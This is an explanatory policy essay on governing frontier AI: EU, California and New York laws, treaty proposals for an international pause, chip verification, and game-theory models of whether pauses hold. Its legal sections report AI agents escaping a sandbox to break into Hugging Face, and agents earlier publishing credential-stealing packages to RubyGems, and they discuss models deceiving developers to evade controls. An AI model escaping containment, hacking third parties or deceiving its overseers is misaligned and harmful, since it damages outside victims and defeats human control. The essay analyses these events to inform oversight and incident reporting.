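The EU AI Act gives regulators stronger powers over frontier models than any other law in force in Europe or the United States. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about two weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company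 with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them a week later and reports that they went to more than 30 companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

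In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the case as the first test of how far the rules reach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. The Commission was still pursuing its questions in late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging European leaders to back full enforcement. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall.

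California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a safety-plan law. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation. A developer may change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore withdraw its promise to pause, as it did in February, without breaking this law.

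New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety plans. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that rule, so neither state's law gives officials direct power to stop a release.

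### What the reporting duties missed

These laws mostly work through disclosure, so the Hugging Face incident was a good test of them. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, shows that OpenAI's duty to report was uncertain in two ways.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Of these, only harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, and lawyers tend to read "property" in this context as physical objects, which the agents did not damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

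The second uncertainty is whether the Act covers the research model behind most of the break-in. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI had no plans to release this one. LawAI thinks the more natural reason for the duty to apply was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, was also involved. If all the agents had run on unreleased models, a company could have argued that it had no duty to the AI Office.

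OpenAI reported one incident under the law but not an earlier one, from May 2026. In that incident, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the duty to report may partly explain the omission.

SB 53 sets a higher bar for reporting. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require physical harm that has already happened. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights count only if someone dies or is injured, and the catastrophic-risk category requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence. An agent that escapes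 its sandbox and hacks another company may fit none of the four kinds. A developer that does have to report need only give a "short and plain" description, and the emergency services office has no power under SB 53 to demand a technical investigation.

An executive order has already told California agencies to recommend a wider definition of critical safety incidents. LawAI proposes making events such as a model's escape from its controls reportable as soon as they happen, even if no one is harmed, and extending the reporting duty to every model a frontier developer builds. It also proposes letting officials compel records and testimony. These changes would help the state see how developers use models internally, the stage that current laws reach least, but would not be enough to let the state stop that use.

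A government could also use older laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to computers a crime. LawAI thinks prosecutors could arguably apply it to hacking by AI agents, but courts would first have to decide whose intent matters when no person chose to break in. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A judgment against the company could make developers take more care with internal tests, but it would come long after the tests that led to the suit.

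### Have the laws changed what developers do?

No published study seems to measure whether a national law can stop unsafe AI development. Such a study would be hard to do well, because the laws are new and the companies most affected had written safety plans before any law required them. The available evidence is a handful of cases, and the clearest involve direct pressure on one company. Anthropic shut off two models within hours of an order and built a new safeguard in under three weeks. OpenAI delayed a launch by about two weeks after a request. Both companies paused training in August after their own security failures, and neither cited a legal order as its reason.

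In September, state legislators who had led the efforts to pass the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois called on the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement at once, with outside verification (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They still wanted government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Their proposal again raises the problem of getting rivals to agree on how fast to go.

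### Defining what the law forbids

A government that wanted to go further and ban dangerous AI would have to define it, most directly by outcome. A statute might forbid "AI that could escape human control", or whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* criticises the second wording, objecting that such a rule cannot take effect until the harm has happened. Although the word "could" covers a risk as well as a result, somebody still has to prove the risk to a court.

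Suppose a law against AI that could escape control had been in force in early 2026. It would have covered OpenAI's research model, as was clear by late July. But before training, no inspector could have shown that this model would find a way out of its sandbox when others had not. OpenAI did not expect it to, and had built the sandbox on that assumption. Regulators could therefore have applied the law to the model only after the break-in.

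The other way is to ban something measurable that tends to accompany the danger, usually training compute. An official can apply such a rule before a training run begins, but a developer can plan around it. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (piece of text) the model is trained on. A model with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens needs 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over California's threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, it needs 9 × 10²⁵ and falls below the threshold, with almost the same abilities.

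A compute threshold also goes out of date. If better methods let developers do three times as much with each operation every year, then after two years a run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁶ today. LawAI expects models below California's threshold to surpass today's best in the near future, and notes that public data do not show whether the research model in the Hugging Face incident was above it. Developers now gain little by staying under the threshold, because crossing it brings only paperwork, but a ban would give them a strong reason to look for gaps in the law.

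Regulators can narrow those gaps by lowering the threshold as methods improve. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its abilities warrant it. The LessWrong lawyer would go further and base the ban on abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people. This approach is based on nuclear agreements, in which inspectors work with fixed quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Developers would be liable for crossing these limits regardless of intent.

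A model's abilities are harder to measure than plutonium, because an inspector can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb but can test a model only once it exists. The test can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed. A law could therefore use limits on abilities to govern internal use and release, if the tests are secure. To stop a training run before it starts, the law would still need a cruder limit, such as one on compute, and officials willing to keep lowering that limit.

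## How long could an international pause hold, and does it need a planned end?

A national law binds only the developers that country has power over. If the United States halted frontier training tomorrow, Chinese companies, which are not far behind, could continue.

In a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

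Catching up is easier than going further, though. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well. He wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. A national halt is therefore a reasonable first step, but an international agreement still needs to follow. According to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the two countries' leaders agreed in May to launch an official dialogue on AI.

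### How a treaty would work

Neither government would trust the other's claim that it had stopped. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, notes that whether an AI agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. Most proposals therefore focus on chips, which inspectors can count.

The most detailed plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the mechanics in *Introducing Plan A*.

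The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them, including TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China. The governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and send auditors to check that they did.

They would then draw up an inventory of the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that each use a power plant's worth of electricity, and the chipmakers' customer records should lead to most of the others. Scher and colleagues would add compulsory reporting, data on power consumption, intelligence work, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each side would assume the other was hiding something. The research group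 Epoch AI estimates that its public database of data centres already covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the figure could be from 30 to 79 percent. Governments should do much better, since they can demand sales records.

Finally, the owners would move their chips into data centres that the other side can inspect. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how the monitoring could work. Devices tap the network inside the data centre and record what passes between the chips. The operator commits to these records so that it cannot alter them later. Inspectors then check random samples to find out whether the chips were training a new model or only running an approved one. They do this in rooms with no outside connection, to keep the company's secrets from leaving.

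Inspectors can keep costs down by checking a random sample of the recorded work. If 1 percent of that work is forbidden and they check 500 records, the chance that they miss all of it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Kokotajlo expects the first round of hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and the equipment to add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

Evading a pause by linking many ordinary computers instead of using data centres looks impractical for now. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread over many places reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

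The monitoring equipment is a bigger worry, because much of it does not exist yet. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get ready. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. Until tamper-resistant devices are available, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which is more reliable but more intrusive.

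### Three versions of the deal

The proposals use similar tools for very different purposes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and recommends a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless government safety institutes find a particular model too risky. The MIRI draft stops large-scale training immediately. Plan A also begins with a full stop, but a temporary one, after which both countries develop AI together under a shared limit on its capabilities.

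| | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Plan A (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Allowed above a compute threshold if the model passes audits | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval above 10²² | Stopped briefly, then resumed under a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Main halt | When safety institutes find unacceptable risk | From the start | In the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts |
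| Chips | Sales reports, customs data and inspections | No more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites | Nearly all in data centres that both countries audit |
| Research on better methods | Not restricted | Restricted by law if it leads towards superintelligence | Published, with regulators slowing it |
| End of the halt | When the institutes are satisfied | When alignment research has a record of success, possibly after decades | Around 2040 if alignment is solved, otherwise later |

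Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times what MIRI's draft treaty would allow. People could still use existing models, and companies could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty would first face export controls and sanctions, and eventually action to disrupt their AI projects.

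The conditional treaty would be the easiest to sign, but it depends most on safety testing. Scholefield and colleagues concede that testing is an immature science, and they cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has written that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If the institutes cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, the treaty's pause might never begin.

### What a hidden 1.5 percent could do

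Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It then assumes, as a worst case, that China has hidden the rest and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, and gain a decisive advantage. Plan A therefore calls for the deal to achieve its purpose within about ten years.

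One reader was baffled that a secret project would need ten years to build superintelligence when the deal in the scenario takes effect about a year before it would otherwise have arrived. The authors replied that progress depends heavily on computing power, and that a secret project would have very little. The project in their scenario has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide.

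That is 0.25 percent of the total, a sixth of the share in Alexander's summary. As a rough illustration (Plan A's own model is more elaborate), suppose a project with a share *c* of the world's computing power advances at *c*ᵃ times the normal speed. If *a* is 0.5, a project with 0.25 percent needs 20 years to do one normal year's work, while one with 1.5 percent needs about 8. If *a* is 0.3, they need about 6 and 3.5 years. The decade therefore depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research, which nobody has measured for a project of this kind. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, calls Plan A's guesses about secret projects plausible but uncertain.

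Some things would make hiding harder than this calculation assumes. Another reader pointed out that AI chips tend to fail after about five years of heavy use, and a secret project could not easily replace them. The project's staff might also defect or talk. Kokotajlo's team expects reliable lie detectors by the late 2030s, which would let officials prove they were not cheating, but the reviewer gives the detectors only about a 70 percent chance of arriving in time.

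### Better methods, cheaper chips and broken treaties

Even if nobody cheats, better methods would weaken a treaty's limits on computing power, just as they weaken a national threshold. Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would be about 59,000 times as efficient after ten years, and the 16 chips that anyone may own without monitoring could do the work of roughly 945,000 of today's chips. Better chips would increase that number further.

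This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. If the restrictions cut the pace of improvement to a tenth, ten years would bring only the threefold gain that now takes one year. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs use no unfamiliar methods. But a sudden jump in progress could undermine the treaty before anyone noticed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of seven in a single step.

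Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research and would require companies to publish their methods. This would remove much of the reason to race for secret advantages and let outsiders check for danger, but it would also give every new method to anyone running a secret project. Plan A accepts this risk and tries to limit the harm by letting AI improve mainly through larger numbers of monitored chips, which do not leak as methods do. Some readers doubted that openness would slow research at all, since scientists like to publish and being first still brings an advantage. One author has since agreed that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

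Governments may also withdraw from a pause. Alexander notes that the START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can reveal whether a rival has broken the rules, but gives neither side a reason to stay in the deal as leaders, technology and relative power change.

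Estimates of how long a pause could last vary accordingly. Plan A estimates that even a well-run complete halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Someone who helped produce the scenario's website would tightly restrict the supply of chips and let research continue more freely, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. These are informed guesses about an untried kind of treaty, but they suggest that a government signing one should plan for ten or twenty years and not count on fifty.

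### "Pause to do what?"

If a pause will end whether or not anyone wants it to, its value depends on what people do during it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has raised this point by asking what a pause would be used to do.

Plan A would use AI to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would stop at systems about as able as the best human experts and put billions of copies to work on the problem. These AIs would work inside sealed data centres, monitored by AIs from other companies and countries. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in ten years by themselves, but he thinks a billion trustworthy AIs of human ability, thinking a hundred times faster, could plausibly do it in a few.

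His case against an open-ended halt follows from this. A complete halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, would use up the same limited time without the AI researchers who might solve the problem before it ran out. It would also forgo most of the economic growth that might keep voters supporting the deal. Plan A pays every American a $45,000 dividend in 2032, and the reviewer thinks a halt without such growth would probably be less stable politically.

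Scher and colleagues regard this use of AI as an irresponsible gamble. Early human-level AIs might not be able to solve alignment, and more capable ones might already be dangerous. Researchers would also need to know that the AIs were honestly trying to help, which is a large part of the alignment problem itself. Kokotajlo himself puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan, and his team gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

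The two camps also need different things from governments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes halting progress from approving further steps. To halt progress, governments have to agree on a line and notice when someone crosses it. A treaty organisation could be good at counting chips for this purpose and still be very bad at approving further steps. For that, governments have to agree that a particular new system is safe enough, while companies press for permission and each country watches for an advantage.

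Plan A would require such judgements each time the ceiling rose. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures. A commenter on the scenario imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and academics start to suspect that its model has become smarter in ways the usual tests don't show. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic crisis over a technical score. The commenter expected this sort of regulation to slow progress by a factor of two at most.

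The MIRI draft suggests that restrictions might end once alignment research has a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that the methods will work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A single, globally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. This only postpones the difficulty, because somebody would still have to decide when the conditions had been met. The draft makes the United States and China the first members of its executive council, so the decision would probably fall to the two countries with the most to gain from restarting.

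### Time without a plan

People who want an immediate halt have two replies to Patel's question. One is that extra time is valuable even if nobody has decided how to use it. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, although it might not be enough. They add that governments need years to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power even if alignment proves easy. A commenter on Plan A compared the Europe of 1926 with the Europe of today, and argued that if the great powers of 2126 get on as well as France and Germany do now, they will be better placed than today's governments to restart AI carefully.

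The point about a century is fair, but the pause has to last that long. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to raise human intelligence during the pause has the same difficulty. Kokotajlo's team discussed the idea with readers and thought a large increase across the whole population would take at least 40 years, because people would have to accept the technology and the first enhanced children would have to grow up. A smaller group of exceptional researchers could be ready sooner, but almost certainly not within ten years if they haven't been born yet.

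The other reply is that a short halt can come first and the plan later. Plan A includes such a halt, since the parties stop all new training while they negotiate the rest. It says that the best versions of Plan S would also stop AI from becoming more capable, give the world several years to think, and then let development resume. Plan A treats Plan S as a serious proposal that might turn out better than its own. On this view, governments need an agreed date or procedure for reconsidering the halt, but they don't need to know beforehand what they will decide. Negotiations could drag on until the halt collapses, so setting a date helps little unless someone has the authority to act on it.

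### What happens when it restarts

A pause could leave the world worse off if AI then advanced faster than it would have without one. Karnofsky raised this worry in 2023 about bans that cover only large training runs. A sceptical commenter on Plan A gave a fuller version. During the pause, researchers keep working in private, engineers get more out of existing models, and chips improve. When the pause ends, companies use all of this at once, and more of them can compete. A dozen laboratories on three continents would be harder to watch than two leading ones.

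Plan A is especially exposed to this problem because it lets the world's stock of chips grow. If the deal broke down, companies could use all of them to race for superintelligence. Kokotajlo estimates that they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had without the deal. Another critic, Tom Davidson, calls these chips "dry tinder". He worries that a shortage of computing power might otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, in which case Plan A would have created the danger.

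The plan's remedy is to ensure that the new chips don't outlast the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two methods, which the countries could combine. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's new data centres. They could also build data centres in third countries, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Both methods require a government to accept the loss of its most valuable industry during a crisis, and the reviewer could not work out how to analyse whether that would succeed.

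One commenter instead proposed that, at the start of a pause, the United States, its allies and China destroy a large share of their existing chips, along with the factories and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If the treaty then failed, rebuilding the industry and training new frontier models might take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another treaty. China has reportedly been trying to build the most advanced kind of lithography machine since about 2019 and hopes to make working chips with one in 2028, which gives this estimate some support. A country that had made such machines before would probably be quicker.

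Scher and colleagues considered this option but chose to keep the chips, mainly so that people could go on using today's AI. They acknowledge that keeping them leaves less time to react if a country breaks out. One of Plan A's authors thought that dismantling the industry was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that it would make hidden chips more dangerous. A country with 100,000 hidden chips would gain little advantage if everyone else had huge data centres, but those chips might be decisive if nobody else had any. Others replied that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would be unlikely to cheat, and would bomb anyone who did.

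The reviewer of Plan A argues that the risk after a pause depends less on how fast AI advances than on how much people know about alignment when the race resumes. If so, a faster race after a pause that produced this knowledge could be safer than a slower race begun without it.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying advanced AI also carries risks. Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics among the dangers it might help prevent. Alignment research makes AI safer to build over time, but the risk from other dangers accumulates during the wait, so at some point waiting longer does more harm than good.

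Suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The first year lowers it by 2 percentage points, the second by 1.8, and so on. If other disasters carry a risk of 0.5 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile for about 14 years, but not at all if research makes no progress. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why Patel's question matters. The benefit of a pause depends on how fast the risk falls during it, whether through a research programme or a wiser world.

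The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts the people who would die during a pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since without it everyone now alive will die of age or illness. In his simplest example, people have about 40 years left on average, but could expect to live around 1,400 years if superintelligence goes well and ends ageing. Someone who cared only about expected years of life should then accept any risk of catastrophe below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than 40.

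That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas a temporary pause would only delay it. When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, he finds that some delay is often worthwhile. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best course is to move quickly until a system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

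About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. Adding these deaths to the 0.5 percent risk in the invented example shortens the worthwhile wait from 14 years to five or six. The result depends especially on Bostrom's assumptions that a successful superintelligence would greatly extend the lives of people already living and that only those people count. Someone who also gives weight to future generations would wait much longer, because a catastrophe would prevent all future lives, while a delay would only postpone them.

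## Why would a safer alternative make governments readier to enforce a pause?

A government that joins a pause gives up the benefits of frontier AI and has to trust its rivals to do the same. A safer alternative would give the government something in return for holding back and make the end of the pause foreseeable, so it would gain less by cheating. Whether it then stays in the agreement depends largely on how dangerous it believes racing to be, and game theory gives a rough idea of how much danger it would have to see.

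### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Bengio describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for everybody to race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, gives the example of a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous weapons with a rival. Each side would do best by speeding up while the other keeps to the limits, though both prefer a treaty to an arms race.

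In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a hare alone. Sharing a stag is best for both, but a hunter who suspects that the other will go after hares should do the same. The game has two equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which neither does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, applies the game to AI, with payoffs of 5 for each state if neither races, 3 for a state that races alone and 0 for the state it leaves behind. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if the other holds back, so each needs only a good reason to believe that the other will.

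Some writers think AI is already a stag hunt. The usual case for the United States to race assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would increase the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy. A government that accepted this would need assurance about its rivals more than a new kind of AI. The case for a safer alternative is aimed at governments that think the danger is smaller or the gains from winning are larger.

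### Dalrymple's model

Dalrymple's 15-year and 5 percent conditions for a new cooperative equilibrium come from a two-player model in an appendix to his 2024 thesis. Each player chooses either mainstream AI or "safe design", which means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until those systems have ended the period of greatest danger. Both players get 0 if there is an accident, and a player who wins the mainstream race without one gets 1.

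Dalrymple assumes that mainstream AI has a 50 percent chance of causing an accident and safe design a 0.6 percent chance. He chose 50 percent to express as little confidence as possible either way. If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one chooses safe design, that player has a 5 percent chance of finishing first. The player who finishes second in a mainstream race gets 10 percent of the winner's value. On the safe path, the player who finishes second gets at least 99 percent, because Dalrymple has a multilateral project in mind.

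The safe path takes time. For the first *T* years it yields only a share *a* of what unrestricted AI would have yielded, and after that it yields everything. Dalrymple discounts the future at 5.33 percent a year, the US federal funds rate when he wrote. The fraction of the total value that a player keeps by choosing the safe path is then

*α* = *a*(1 − *γ*ᵀ) + *γ*ᵀ, where *γ* = 1/1.0533.

In his main example, the path takes 10 years and yields 16.9 percent in the meantime, which makes *α* about 66 percent. The payoffs to one player are these:

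| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe design** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Mainstream AI** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The game is a stag hunt, so each player does best to match the other's choice. A player who races against a safe rival wins 95 percent of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, so they are worth 0.475 on average. The few races that the safe player wins bring the racer's total to 0.51. If both play safe, each gets 0.66, so neither gains by switching to racing. But a player who expects the other to race should race too, because racing then yields 0.28 and playing safe yields only 0.08.

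Solving the model for other values gives the longest safe path on which cooperation still holds:

| Share of AI's value available in the meantime | Longest path that resists defection |
|---|---|
| None | 13 years |
| 5 percent | 14 years |
| 20 percent | 18 to 19 years |
| Just over 50 percent | No limit |

A path of exactly 15 years with a 5 percent yield narrowly fails to sustain cooperation, because racing alone is then worth 0.50 and cooperating 0.48. More importantly, raising the yield from zero to 5 percent lengthens the longest workable path by only one year. Unless an alternative can supply a large part of what unrestricted AI would, it helps in this model mainly by bringing the end of the pause closer.

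If safe design would take more than about 25 years and yield little or nothing in the meantime, both players would rather both race than both wait. Dalrymple calls this zone "deadlock". In 2024 he thought most people expected safe design to take 30 years of research and yield 3 percent, which falls in this zone. He hoped a successful programme would persuade them that it would take 13 years and yield 6 percent, which would make the game a stag hunt. The demonstrations he planned were therefore meant to change what governments believed well before the technology was finished.

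The assumption that the safe path shares its benefits almost equally deserves more attention than the 15 years and the 5 percent. If the player in second place kept only 10 percent, as in the mainstream race, cooperation would be worth 0.36 and racing alone 0.48, and the stag hunt would turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the 10-year example, the second player has to keep roughly half for the game to remain a stag hunt. A safer technology that one country or company kept to itself would therefore do little to help a pause.

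The other assumption may make the alternative look more necessary than it is. Dalrymple measures the safe path only by how much of AI's value it captures, so a state that gave up advanced AI for good would score 0, the same as in an accident. Most governments would surely rather go without superintelligence than suffer a catastrophe. In his model, a permanent halt resists defection even without an alternative if a government values a future without advanced AI at more than about half of a clean win, on a scale where an accident is 0.

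### A worked example

A simpler game treats the loss of AI's benefits separately from catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states can each race or hold back. If either races, there is a probability *r* of a catastrophe in which each state loses 200. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone gains 100, and two racing states gain 50 each. A state that holds back while the other races gains nothing and still faces the risk. Racing alone is therefore worth 100(1 − *r*) − 200*r*, or 100 − 300*r*.

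A pause with no end and no alternative gives both states 0. A safe path gives each state 5 percent of its 50 for the first 15 years and all of it after that. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the safe path is worth 50 × (0.05 × 0.52 + 0.48), or about 25, to each state. If it takes 40 years instead, it is worth about 9.

| Probability of catastrophe (*r*) | Value of racing alone | Plain pause (0) | 15-year safe path (25) | 40-year safe path (9) |
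|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 30% | 10 | Fails | Holds | Fails, narrowly |
| 40% | −20 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Each side wants to keep a plain pause only if *r* is above 33 percent. The 15-year path lowers that threshold to 25 percent, so between those two figures each side would keep the agreement only if it included the alternative. Below 25 percent, the alternative doesn't offer enough to prevent defection, and above 33 percent, fear alone can sustain a pause. A 40-year path lowers the threshold only to about 30 percent.

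The exact position of the band means little, because it depends on the invented losses. If a catastrophe lost each state 1,000 instead of 200, the alternative would matter between about 7 and 9 percent. The more general result is that such a band exists, which shows why people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about whether an alternative is needed. People will think it makes no difference if they expect governments either to come to see racing as near-suicidal or never to take the risk seriously.

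The yield during the pause adds little, as in Dalrymple's model. A 15-year pause would still be worth 24 even if it yielded nothing until the last day, provided the full yield followed. But this assumes that AI will be safe to release when the pause ends, so a research programme has to make that date believable.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout. If the rival is racing, a state that joins in gets 50 − 250*r*, and one that holds back gets −200*r*. The difference is 50(1 − *r*), so joining in is better unless catastrophe is certain. Similarly, in the 10-year example from Dalrymple's model, racing stops being an equilibrium only when the players believe that mainstream AI has more than about a 90 percent chance of an accident.

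A safer alternative can reduce how much trust a pause requires, but states still need verification, such as inspections of chips and data centres, to raise their confidence that others will comply. At *r* = 40 percent, a state should join a plain pause only if it is at least 60 percent confident that the other will comply. With the 15-year safe path, 40 percent confidence is enough. At *r* = 30 percent, the safe path requires 70 percent confidence, and no amount of confidence would justify joining a plain pause. An alternative is therefore useful even above the middle band, where a plain pause could in theory hold without it.

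### What governments believe about the danger

The accident risk in these games is the risk that governments believe exists. With Dalrymple's 10-year path and 5.33 percent discount rate, governments cooperate only if they believe the risk is at least about 34 percent. If they discounted the future at only 1 percent a year, 9 percent would be enough. The model treats each country as a single player with no elections, but a politician who expects to face voters in two years probably discounts the future at far more than 5 percent.

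Governments also need to believe that their rivals see the danger. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple said that a state that doubts its rival understands the danger will expect the rival to surge ahead, as in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought that the leaders of the frontier laboratories already had common knowledge of the risk, but that the key decision-makers in governments did not. Evidence of danger can therefore move countries into the cooperative range without any new technology, provided they can see one another reacting to it.

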